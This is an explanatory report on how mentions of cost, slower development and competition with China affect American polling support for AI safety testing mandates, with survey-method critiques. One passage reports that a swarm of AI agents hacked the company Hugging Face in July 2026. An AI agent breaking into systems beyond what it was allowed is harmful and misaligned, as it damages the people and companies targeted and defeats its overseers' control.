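# How Cost, Speed and China-Competition Framings Change Public Support for AI Safety Testing Mandates

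## What a tradeoff question can and cannot show

A testing mandate is a legal duty to have an AI system tested for safety, usually before its release. The tester may be the developer, a government body or an independent expert, and current American proposals include all three. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before deployment for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill under which large developers would test their own models and registered outside evaluators would regularly review them, according to Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). OpenAI asked Congress in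 September for national rules with independent assessment and evaluation before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

Polls find that large majorities of Americans support mandatory AI safety testing. Opponents argue that testing takes time and money, and that the United States could lose its lead over China in the meantime. Some pollsters therefore include these drawbacks in their questions. The framing is the consideration that a pollster puts beside the policy, here slower development, cost, or competition with China. Erosion is the fall in support, in percentage points, between a question that mentions no drawback and one that does. A poll can include a very hard question about AI without measuring erosion, because that depends on how the pollster set up the comparison.

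### The argument from speed, cost and China

President Donald Trump has used the competition argument even against voluntary testing. On May 21, 2026, he was due to sign an executive order inviting AI companies to share advanced models with the government before launch, but he called off the signing hours before the ceremony. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) cites sources who said that one draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, while some of the companies preferred something like 14. Trump told reporters that the order "could've been a blocker". CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* quotes him as saying "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and reports that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before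 Signing* (2026) reports that he also feared the order would hold back an industry that was generating investment and jobs.

The arguments about speed, cost and China are connected. A review delays a product, the delay costs its maker money, and a foreign rival who bears neither burden gains ground. The last step is the most persuasive, because a 90-day delay can seem tolerable until someone else is using those 90 days. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country gains more security by moving a month faster than by letting regulators use that month to reduce risks. He finds this belief among companies as well as politicians. In March 2025 OpenAI, which now wants mandatory rules, warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

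On June 2, Trump signed a slimmer order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars interpreting the program as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so neither version was a testing mandate. President Biden's 2023 order came closer because it required companies to share safety test results for models above a certain capability, but Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. It is unclear how voluntary the new program is in practice. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), from CBS News, reports that the White House finalized the framework in August without releasing it, and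 Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system.

If the argument about competition with China could stop a voluntary program for two weeks and cut its review period by two thirds, opponents of a mandatory one will probably rely on it heavily, so its effect on public support matters.

### Asking without a price

On June 18 and 19, 2026, the American survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about several AI regulations without mentioning cost, speed or competition with China. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 13, 2026) reports that 89% support requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, including 53% who support it strongly, and 11% oppose it. Support was similar across parties, at 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both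 parties agree on?* (2026).

This is a baseline question, which describes the policy without mentioning a downside. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) offered four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and no "not sure" option. People without a view had to choose one of these, and many probably chose support because the question gave them no reason to oppose the policy. There may be many such people. When the same respondents were asked whether the government or the companies should have the final say in safety disputes, and could answer "I'm not sure", 35% did so.

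Verasight asked people how concerned they were about the United States falling behind China, but didn't present this as a consequence of regulation. Only 25% were very concerned and 35% were not concerned at all, the weakest result among the six worries listed. By comparison, 51% were very concerned about AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The China framing could still change people's views, because even a low-ranked worry can matter once someone ties it to a particular policy, but a list of worries can't show whether this happens.

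### From one hard question to an experiment

The simplest way to measure support for a policy despite a drawback is a single tradeoff question, which states the drawback and asks whether the respondent still wants the policy. If 72% say yes to testing "even if it slows development", nobody can tell from this figure whether 73% or 95% would have said yes without those five words. Asking the same people both versions in a row does not cleanly isolate the drawback's effect, because some will repeat their first answer to stay consistent and others will take the second question as a hint to reconsider.

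In a forced choice, respondents pick one of two stated positions, sometimes with a "not sure" option. For example, a pollster might offer "test AI models first, even if that takes longer" and "move fast, so that China does not get ahead". This is a fair way to learn which goal people put first when they cannot have both, but a poor way to measure how many want testing. People who want both testing and speed have to pick one, and the split depends on how attractive the pollster makes the alternative to testing.

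Other surveys have respondents read a case for the policy and a case against it, and often rate how convincing each one is, before saying where they stand. This format is the closest of these to a real debate. If the pollster also asks for a view at the start, the two answers give a before-and-after change, but that change combines the effects of all the arguments and the extra time to think. A fall of 5 points could mean that the China argument lowered support by 10 points and the safety argument raised it by 5. To separate these effects, the researcher would have to randomly vary which arguments people hear.

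A split-sample experiment randomly assigns survey respondents to different wordings of a question, in this case one that mentions the tradeoff and one that doesn't. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, party, interest in AI and everything else, so the researcher can attribute a difference in their answers to the wording. Among the designs here, only this one directly identifies how much support falls when the question mentions the tradeoff. The two versions must be otherwise identical. If the second version also replaces "independent experts" with "the government", the researcher can't tell how much of the drop is due to each change.

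Suppose that a pollster asks 500 people a baseline question and 80% support a testing mandate, while another 500, chosen at random from the same sample, get the tradeoff question and 72% support it. The erosion is 8 points. Two random groups will always differ a little by luck, and the standard error of the difference gives the usual size of that luck:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 500) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

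A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of roughly 3 to 13 points. The pollster can be fairly confident that the price reduced support for the policy, but cannot say whether the loss was slight or serious. Halving the standard error would take four times as many respondents.

Real polls are somewhat less precise because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds noise. Verasight's margin of error, which accounts for weighting, is 2.8 points, compared with about 2.4 for a simple random sample of the same size. The same proportional increase would widen the interval in the example to about 2 to 14.

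The June survey contains a split-sample experiment on a different subject. Verasight asked 841 respondents about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and asked 849 others about the same proposal from "a Senator". Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it. By the formula above, the interval for that 5-point gap runs from about 0.5 to 9.5 points, and allowing for weighting widens it just enough to reach zero. Among Republicans the gap was 11 points (48% with the name, 59% without), but a party subgroup is much smaller than the full half-sample, so its interval is wider. Claims about which groups withdraw support under a framing nearly always rest on such subgroups.

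A conjoint experiment also relies on random assignment. Respondents choose between policy packages, typically two at a time, and the researcher randomly varies the packages' features, such as who does the testing, how strict the rules are, and how much delay they cause. The results are usually reported as marginal means, where a feature's marginal mean is the share of times people choose a package when it contains that feature. When every choice is between two packages, half of all packages win, so 50% is neutral. A marginal mean of 56% for mandatory testing therefore means that it has an advantage over the alternatives, not that 56% of the public supports a mandate.

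If delay or cost is among the features, the researcher can measure its causal effect on a package's chance of being chosen. This effect is not erosion as defined above, because nobody has been asked for a plain yes or no to the mandate. To learn whether delay hurts packages with testing more than it hurts other packages, the researcher has to compare packages that combine testing and delay with packages that have only one of them.

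### Why subtraction is no substitute

Without an experiment, subtracting one pollster's tradeoff figure from another's baseline figure does not show that the tradeoff eroded support. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans would keep AI safety rules even if it meant slower development. Verasight found 89% support with a question that mentioned no tradeoff. The 9-point gap is close to the one in the invented example, but it should not be read as the effect of the tradeoff.

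The two questions concern different policies, safety rules in general and independent review of the most powerful systems. They were also asked in different years, and in between Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that it says can exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. Polling firms also recruit respondents differently. Verasight finds its panel through random postal addresses, random text messages and targeted online invitations. Other pollsters use opt-in panels of people who signed up to take online surveys, or draw a fresh random sample of the population. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for everything that leads someone to join a panel.

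Answer options alone can produce gaps larger than any framing effect. In the Verasight survey, 49% of respondents said the government should have the final say in safety disputes, 15% said the companies should, and 35% chose "I'm not sure". If that last option were removed and the undecided split in the same proportions as the others, the government's share would rise to 77% without anyone changing their mind. The published margin of error covers chance in drawing the sample, not the effect of the answer options.

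### Whether the price is real

Even a well-run experiment can have questionable wording. Respondents asked whether they would support testing "even if the United States falls behind China" have to accept for the moment that testing might have that result, which is a disputed claim.

Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice falsely promises a lasting lead, faster innovation and security. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that dropping oversight helps dangerous capabilities spread to adversaries. His innovation argument is the weakest of the three, since much of the research he cites for it concerns environmental rules, as he acknowledges.

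China's own record is more direct evidence. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Chinese developers have had to register public generative AI models since 2023 and test them before release with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, at least 90% of which a model must answer "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI, but China still largely caught up with the United States. Sheehan does not credit the regulation for this; he thinks capital, researchers and computing power matter far more than policy. Nor can anyone observe how fast Chinese firms would have moved without the tests. In his account, the tests slowed releases, at least at first, but the predicted loss of competitiveness, which politicians tend to merge with slower development, did not follow. A pollster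 therefore has better evidence for presenting "slower development" as the downside of testing than for presenting defeat by China.

The reply is that voters hear the claim stated as fact anyway. In a television interview in November 2026, Trump said he did not mind guardrails unless they would leave the country in "a deep second position" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He also said that "China has no guardrails, by the way" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*), which is hard to reconcile with the rules Sheehan describes. Supporters of regulation accept part of the same framing. A new cross-party caucus in the House wants to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A pollster who wants to know how well support for a mandate would withstand this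 argument has good reason to state it as bluntly as the President does.

That defence works better for measuring how people respond to a slogan than for measuring what they would give up. A tradeoff question may exaggerate the drop in support because it states a drawback without the rebuttal people would hear in a campaign. It can also understate the drop, because a respondent who doesn't believe testing would set the country back can say yes to "even if we fall behind" without agreeing to give anything up. To distinguish that respondent from one who believes in the drawback and accepts it, the pollster would also need to ask whether respondents believe it.

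## Slower development: Gallup in 2025 and Quinnipiac in 2026

Gallup in spring 2025 and Quinnipiac University in September 2026 both asked Americans to weigh AI safety rules against slower development. Support for the rules was 80% in Gallup's poll and 86% in Quinnipiac's, and 9% took the other side in each. Those figures are very high for a policy with a stated drawback, but they are weaker evidence about testing mandates than they look, partly because of the questions' wording and partly because most Americans don't seem to mind slower AI development.

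### Gallup's choice between rules and speed

Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on keeping the United States ahead in AI and other technologies. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that respondents chose between two government priorities. One was to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, and the other was to develop those capabilities "as quickly as possible" even if that meant reducing the rules. Overall, 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. SCSP's involvement makes the result a little more credible, since its mission gave it no obvious reason to want a question that favored caution.

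This is a forced choice with an "unsure" option rather than a plain tradeoff question. Gallup stated a downside for both positions, which is fairer than stating one only for the rules, but the speed option was extreme because it combined maximum speed with weaker protections. No option fit people who want faster development under the current rules, or people who oppose new rules but see no reason to scrap old ones. Most of them probably chose the rules or said they were unsure. The 9% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many Americans would give up safety protections for speed, but not of how many would object to a new testing requirement.

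The word "maintain" makes this worse because it implies that the country already has such rules, and people tend to prefer an existing arrangement to a change. There were few such rules at the federal level in spring 2025, because Trump had already repealed Biden's order that companies share their safety test results. A testing mandate would be a new requirement, which people who want to keep existing rules may not support.

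Gallup's question also combined AI safety with data security. Many people have had a password stolen or received a letter about a data breach, but hardly anyone has personal experience of an AI model failing a safety test. Respondents who cared only about personal data could have chosen the rules for that reason, and the 80% counts them together with those who feared dangerous models.

Vigers and Lall acknowledge that the poll did not explore which specific rules Americans want to keep. "Rules" could mean a label on a chatbot or a 90-day government review, and each respondent could imagine a version they found tolerable. The ambiguity also affects how much delay respondents had in mind. A label delays nothing, so a person thinking of labels could accept "slower development" without expecting any slowdown.

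The survey apparently had no baseline version of this question. In the closest comparison, 97% of respondents agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. The apparent 17-point drop from 97% to 80% consists mostly of people who did not take a side, since 11% of respondents were unsure and only 9% chose speed. The 97% also includes people who would accept rules that companies write for themselves. When Gallup asked who should write the rules, 54% said the government, 53% said companies working together, and 16% said each company on its own. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer, since these shares add up to 123%.

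Gallup also asked about testing, without mentioning any trade-off. In that question, 72% said independent experts should test and evaluate AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. These shares add up to 157%, so respondents could choose more than one tester, and the share who want testing by somebody is probably higher than 72%. The results don't show how many people want the law to require testing.

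The 72% should not be used as a baseline for the 80%, because that comparison would imply that mentioning slower development raised support by 8 points, which is not credible. The testing question is more useful for comparing testers. A mandate that relied on companies to test their own models would start from much weaker support than one that brought in outsiders.

Most respondents who chose the rules also wanted the United States to lead in AI. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, and since 80% chose the rules, at least 59% must have held both views. Few of them could have been counting on a comfortable lead, since only 12% of respondents thought the country was moving ahead of others in AI, while 22% thought it was falling behind. But Gallup asked them to accept slower development, not losing to a rival, and a respondent could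 reasonably think the country would develop AI more slowly and still stay ahead.

### Trust in AI, and Gallup's 2026 survey

Vigers and Lall report that 56% of respondents who chose speed trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 30% of those who chose the rules. The national figure was 31%, so the people who chose speed were the ones who differed from the average. Few respondents chose speed, so the 56% figure is less precise than the 30%.

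It isn't clear why trust in AI and a preference for speed go together. Trust may make rules look unnecessary, or enthusiasm from another source, such as a job in the industry, may produce both. Trust was also higher among people who use AI, at 46%. This suggests that support for rules could fade without any argument about China or costs, if more people use AI, come to trust it, and lose interest in regulating it.

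So far, greater use of AI has not brought greater trust. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports a June 2026 web survey of 3,152 adults, in which use of AI had risen considerably but trust remained low and largely unchanged. In the same survey, 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also found that use had grown. In March 2026, 27% of Americans volunteered that they had never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025. Frequent use doesn't seem to ease people's worries much either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users were worried by AI in August 2026, compared with half of all Americans.

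Gallup's summary of the June survey covers use, trust, training and jobs, but gives no new figure for the choice between rules and speed. Repeating that question with the same wording and the same kind of sample would be the best way to measure whether public opinion has changed since 2025. Even a repeat in June would have been too early to capture the effect of the events that followed.

### Quinnipiac after a summer of incidents

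In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was one of several security breaches that summer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later promised to slow development of the most advanced models and called for stricter safeguards. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The survey ended two days before Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to police themselves, so the agreement could not have reassured respondents.

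Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% support requiring AI companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% oppose it. This question poses a true tradeoff, and it is much closer to a testing mandate than Gallup's because "requiring" makes it a duty and "independent" should rule out standards that a company sets for itself.

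A safety standard still isn't the same as a test, and the question leaves open who would check whether a model meets the standard, whether they would do so before its release, and what would happen if it failed. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill, with its 30-day review by the National Security Agency, would fit the question's description only loosely, and someone could support independent standards but dislike having a spy agency inspect commercial software. Quinnipiac's respondents also agreed to a delay without being told how long it would be.

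The same poll also asked about guardrails for AI systems without mentioning a tradeoff. 91% said it was important for the United States to establish them, including 74% who called it very important, and 7% said it was not. Because the same people answered both questions, the 5-point gap between 91% and 86% does not come from differences between samples. But the gap does not measure support lost to the tradeoff, because Quinnipiac asked how important guardrails are, which is easier to agree with than a legal requirement. Even if the two questions were comparable, the share against would have risen by only two points, from 7% to 9%.

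In addition, 81% of respondents said safety should come before innovation, but 69% agreed that staying ahead of China is important. As with Gallup, the groups have to overlap, so at least 55% of Americans both support the standards and consider the competition important. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how respondents rank competition with China against AI safety. Other pollsters have tried to find out with forced-choice questions that name China.

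A companion release suggests that some of the 86% support is fairly weakly held. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% of registered voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. That is 15 points lower than support for the standards, even though this result doesn't involve a slowdown. Registered voters differ from all adults, and "stricter" may put off people who think the current level is about right. But it is easier to approve of a policy than to let it influence a vote, and a legislator deciding whether to back a mandate would care more about the votes.

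Quinnipiac then offered four views of what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose. Only 14% wanted them to continue at the current pace and 5% to go faster, according to the Arabic-language elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. A CNBC poll in October made voters choose between a pause until Congress adopts safety rules and carrying on so as not to fall behind China, and 52% chose the pause, as UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports. Some of that 52% would presumably have picked "slow down" if the poll had offered it.

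### When slower development is not a price

The answers about pace affect how to interpret the 86%. If 77% of Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, then most of the public would welcome the outcome in "even if it slows down AI development." The question measures willingness to accept a tradeoff only among people who would see a slowdown as a loss. In Quinnipiac's poll, those are mainly the 19% who want the current pace or a faster one.

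The 9% who oppose the standards could all belong to this group. If so, nearly half of the people who see slower development as a real drawback oppose the standards, which is a far less impressive result than 86% support. If the opponents are spread more widely, fewer of the 19% oppose the standards. A cross-tabulation of the two questions would show which is closer to the truth, and it would be a better measure of the slowdown argument's power than the headline figure.

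Another poll from September confirms that few Americans want AI to develop faster. The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, found that 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The pollsters asked about the pace without mentioning a policy, so the answers don't depend on how much people like safety rules. About half of adults considered it highly important for the government to promote innovation, while eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control.

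The parties differ more on the pace of AI development than on safety rules. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans. A slowdown is therefore a drawback, or at least no benefit, for many more Republicans, and we should expect them to drop their support for safety rules more often when a pollster mentions it. Gallup's party gap of 9 points fits that expectation, since Verasight found a gap of only 4 points when it asked about independent review without mentioning a tradeoff. This is only weak evidence, because the two pollsters asked about different policies.

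"Slower development" is also abstract. It could mean a delay in the next version of a chatbot, which many people would hardly notice, or a delay in a treatment for a disease. Naming what would be delayed would give respondents who dislike AI in general a reason to hesitate. Neither Gallup nor Quinnipiac did this, so we can't tell from their results how support would hold up if opponents talked about delayed cancer drugs instead of "AI capabilities".

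The wording of the 2025 Axios Harris 100 survey, part of a yearly ranking of company reputations, strongly favored caution by pairing it with a benefit (getting it right) and pairing speed with a penalty (mistakes). In May 2025, 77% of 2,123 adults wanted businesses to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). The other 23% preferred to advance rapidly despite possible errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The two shares add up to 100%, which leaves nobody undecided. The question was also about how companies should behave, and people can want companies to be careful without wanting a law that requires it.

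An earlier survey made a stronger case for speed. In January 2024, Verasight told respondents that some people want to speed AI up because it will make lives better and economies richer, while others want to slow it down because of its safety risks. Respondents could also take neither side. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports that 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% towards speeding up, and 29% neither way. Only 24% fully favored a slowdown. The sixteen months between the surveys may explain some of the gap between Verasight's 47% and Axios Harris's 77%, but the share favoring speed was almost the same in both, at 24% and 23%. Most of the gap corresponds to the respondents who took neither side, an option Axios Harris did not offer.

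Quinnipiac's finding that 81% put safety before innovation looks less reliable for a similar reason. Rutgers found in August that 59% want strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25% want minimal regulation to promote innovation. Both surveys set safety against innovation, and they took place within about two months of each other. But "strict regulation" is a stronger demand than putting safety first, since a person can put safety first and still want only moderate regulation.

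Differences by age are harder to interpret than differences by party. In the Axios Harris survey, 91% of Baby Boomers preferred to go slowly, compared with 77% of Generation X, 74% of Generation Z and 63% of Millennials. AP-NORC found the opposite for the youngest and oldest groups, with people under 30 more concerned about the pace of AI than people 60 or over. Young people's opinions may have shifted between May 2025 and September 2026. A simpler explanation is that "get it right the first time" appeals to older people as a maxim about good workmanship, whatever they think about AI. No one can say with much confidence whether younger or older people are more willing to accept a slowdown until a pollster asks both groups the same question twice.

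### Why 80% and 86% are not a trend

The full set of answers from Gallup and Quinnipiac does not support the claim that public backing for safety rules rose as AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems, although comparing the two polls' results suggests a 6-point rise.

| | Gallup, spring 2025 | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For the rules or standards | 80% | 86% |
| Against | 9% | 9% |
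| Unsure or no answer | 11% | 5% |
| For, among those who took a side | 90% | 91% |

Opposition was the same in both polls. The 6-point gap in support comes entirely from the difference in how many people did not take a side, and it shrinks to less than one point when we exclude them.

The polling method probably explains much of this. Gallup's panel members mostly answer online, where "unsure" can appear on screen as an option. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that live interviewers called landlines and cell phones for its May survey of adults. If September's poll worked the same way, respondents would usually have had to volunteer that they had no opinion, which people do less often than they tick a box. Some people also prefer to give an interviewer the answer that sounds responsible, which on this subject is safety.

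The people who told Gallup they were unsure were not hidden enthusiasts for speed, either. Their level of trust in AI follows roughly from the published figures. If 31% of all respondents trusted AI, along with 30% of the 80% who chose the rules and 56% of the 9% who chose speed, then the share among the unsure was

(0.31 − 0.80 × 0.30 − 0.09 × 0.56) / 0.11 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

Rounding in the published percentages makes this estimate very imprecise, but it can't raise the figure above about 37%, still far below the 56% among those who chose speed. On this measure, the unsure resemble the people who chose the rules, and most of them would probably have chosen the rules too if a telephone interviewer had pressed them for an answer.

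The 6-point gap between the two polls is statistically significant, but it is not a trend. Quinnipiac's 86% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, allowing for weighting. Sampling error alone could plausibly explain the gap only if Gallup had surveyed just two or three hundred people, and its national surveys are much larger than that.

The two polls asked very different questions. Gallup asked people to choose between two priorities, one of which was keeping rules on safety and data security. Quinnipiac asked whether they supported a single policy, imposing independent standards on companies. Much smaller changes to a question can move a result by more than 6 points. In 2023 YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, then asked a question that largely copied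 YouGov's, and support was 51%. Its question said that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter for a pause, where one YouGov version had mentioned more than a thousand, and it added a short account of what other technology leaders thought. The opposing view was probably not the only cause of the drop, since one YouGov version had also included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% support.

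A different pair of polls gives the opposite result, but the comparison is no better than the first because it also matches a two-way choice about getting things right with a four-way choice about safety evaluation. In May 2025, 77% told Axios Harris that companies should take AI slowly, and in September 2026, 77% told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop, which would suggest that the summer's incidents had no effect.

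Questions that Quinnipiac asked in both March and September are a better guide to how opinion changed over the summer. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March, despite the attack on Hugging Face in between. Opposition to a new data center in the respondent's own community rose from 65% to 72% over the same six months, but anger about electricity prices is at least as likely a cause as fear of rogue agents. Since some attitudes to AI became more negative in 2026 and others barely changed, the news alone does not justify assuming that support for safety standards rose.

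## Losing ground to China: forced choices from Change Research, Fox News and the AI Policy Institute

When pollsters make American voters choose between AI safety and staying ahead of other countries, most choose safety. In a Change Research poll in March 2025, 62% chose strict rules, and in a Fox News poll that December, 80% chose careful development. But few pollsters have asked voters to accept that the United States would fall behind. Fox News left that loss out of its safety option, and the AI Policy Institute's 2024 safety option included a national security benefit. Support looks much weaker in a March 2026 question that named China taking the lead as a possible result of strict regulation and gave no reason to regulate, with only 43% of voters saying limited regulation was the bigger risk.

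### Change Research and the price of the lead

President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its technological lead. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) describes a survey meant to test that argument with voters. His firm, Change Research, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, and asked about AI rules that would slow development and rules that could cede the lead in AI to China. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans favored it than opposed it, including when it might mean losing the lead to China.

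The gap between the two versions would be the most useful number in the poll. Swartz's text describes majorities and party patterns without stating that gap, and it does not specify who saw which version. If Change Research gave both to everyone, the wish to stay consistent will probably have narrowed the gap. If it gave each version to a random half, about 1,351 people answered each one. With support around 60%, the smallest gap that such a design could distinguish from luck is about

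1.96 × √(2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,351) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.

If Republicans made up two-fifths of the sample, the margin of error among them would be about 6 points. Weighting would raise both that margin and the full-sample margin a little. The poll was therefore large enough to detect a serious loss of support, but it could have missed a small loss within one party.

Even if each version had gone to a random half of the sample, the results would not measure how much support a drawback erodes, because both versions mention one. The difference in support between the versions would show how much more voters mind losing the lead than slowing down. That comparison is useful because most Americans seem to want slower AI development anyway. A Chinese lead is harder to welcome, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast in the United States has no reason to be pleased that it is moving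 just as fast in China.

If Swartz describes the wording accurately, it complicates the comparison. The rules in the slower-development version favor "safety and data security", much like those in Gallup's question, while the China version refers to stricter rules in general. The China version also presents losing the lead only as a possibility, so "Even If It Means Falling Behind China" is a stronger claim than the question supports.

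A year earlier, Change Research (2025) had asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question about AI regulation without naming China. The safety option was that the government should have "strict rules to make AI safe and fair", even if this slowed innovation and made "American companies less competitive globally". The speed option was "fewer rules so the U.S. can innovate quickly and compete globally", even if this meant greater AI risks. Respondents could also answer "not sure".

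Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) reports that 62% chose strict rules and 20% chose fewer rules, leaving 18% who chose neither. Democrats were the most likely to choose strict rules, but majorities of independents and Republicans also did.

This is the fairest of the forced choices about competition because both options pair benefits with drawbacks. But the safety option has two drawbacks, so a voter who rejected it may have been thinking of innovation, competitiveness or both. The word "fair" also gives people a second reason to favor rules. Someone who worries about biased hiring software could choose strict rules without caring whether anyone tests a model for dangerous capabilities.

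The 62% of voters who chose the safety option in the Change Research poll accepted a loss of competitiveness as well as slower innovation. The firm's summary quotes the option only as far as "even if it slows innovation" and omits the loss of competitiveness, so the result is more impressive than the summary suggests.

They had also just answered a question that reminded them that the government has policies to slow China's AI development, and one possible answer was that protecting America's lead is vital. If this reminder had any effect, it probably helped the speed option. By the firm's count, 65% of voters considered preserving the lead a worthwhile goal, including 53% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 80% of Republicans. The count seems to include people who liked the goal but thought current policies were not working and hurt American companies.

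Since 62% chose strict rules and 65% endorsed the lead, at least 27% must have done both, in consecutive questions. Among Republicans, 80% endorsed the lead and more than half chose strict rules, so at least 30% must have done both. These voters either ranked safety above the lead or doubted that rules would endanger it, but the survey doesn't show which.

The order of the answers may have helped the strict-rules option. Change Research marked several other questions in the survey for reversing the order of answers, but not the AI question, so everyone apparently saw strict rules first. People who answer on a screen are somewhat more likely to pick what they read first, but that effect is usually small and probably doesn't explain the 42-point lead for strict rules.

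Swartz sees a consistent pattern across the two surveys, but Republicans may be an exception. In 2025 a majority of them chose strict rules. For 2026, Swartz says that more of them wanted regulation than opposed it, wording that usually means support fell short of a majority. If Republican support did drop, the harsher tradeoff in the 2026 question could explain it, but so could a year of arguments against AI rules from the President and his allies.

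### Fox News, with China and without it

Fox News asked voters about AI priorities in December 2025 and May 2026, and they split 80% to 19% both times, although only the December question mentioned China. The two questions differ in too many other ways for the matching results to show that the China argument has no effect.

In December, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority for American policy on AI development should be. The speed option was "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations", and the safety option was "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". Eighty percent chose careful development, 19% chose rapid advancement and 1% did not know. The pollsters rotated the order of the options and drew the sample at random from a national voter file, which is sounder than recruiting some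 respondents through social media advertisements, as Change Research does.

Undecided voters account for most of the gap between this 80% and Change Research's 62%. Fox News lists "don't know" in parentheses, which usually means that interviewers accept the answer but do not read it out. Among people who took a side, support for the safety option was 81% in the Fox News poll and 76% in the Change Research poll.

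The December question doesn't mention a downside to either option. Nothing in the safety option implies that careful development would let China pull ahead, so a voter could choose it and still expect the United States to keep its lead. The word "maintain" encourages this expectation because it implies that the country is already ahead. This means that 80% preferred one attractive goal to another when neither choice required giving anything up.

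The question doesn't mention rules either. A voter who trusts companies to be careful on their own belongs in the 80%, as does one who wants the government to license every model. Some voters who chose speed also want regulation. The previous question asked whom voters most trusted to regulate AI, and only 11% said nobody should regulate it. Since 19% then chose rapid advancement, roughly 7% or more of all voters must have named a regulator and still put speed first, even if everyone who answered "don't know" to the earlier question chose speed. That is more than a third of those who chose speed.

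Earlier questions in the Fox News survey probably helped the safety option. Respondents had just been asked whether AI would increase income inequality and who should regulate it, both "effects within the United States", whereas Change Research's respondents had just considered China. Such reminders matter more when people have not thought much about a subject, and AI was not one of voters' main concerns. In the Fox News survey, 63% were extremely or very concerned about it, which put it eighth among ten issues, far behind prices at 90%.

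*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that a majority of every group chose caution. Women, Democrats, liberals, mothers and voters under 30 leaned further towards caution than men, Republicans, conservatives, fathers and voters aged 65 or over.

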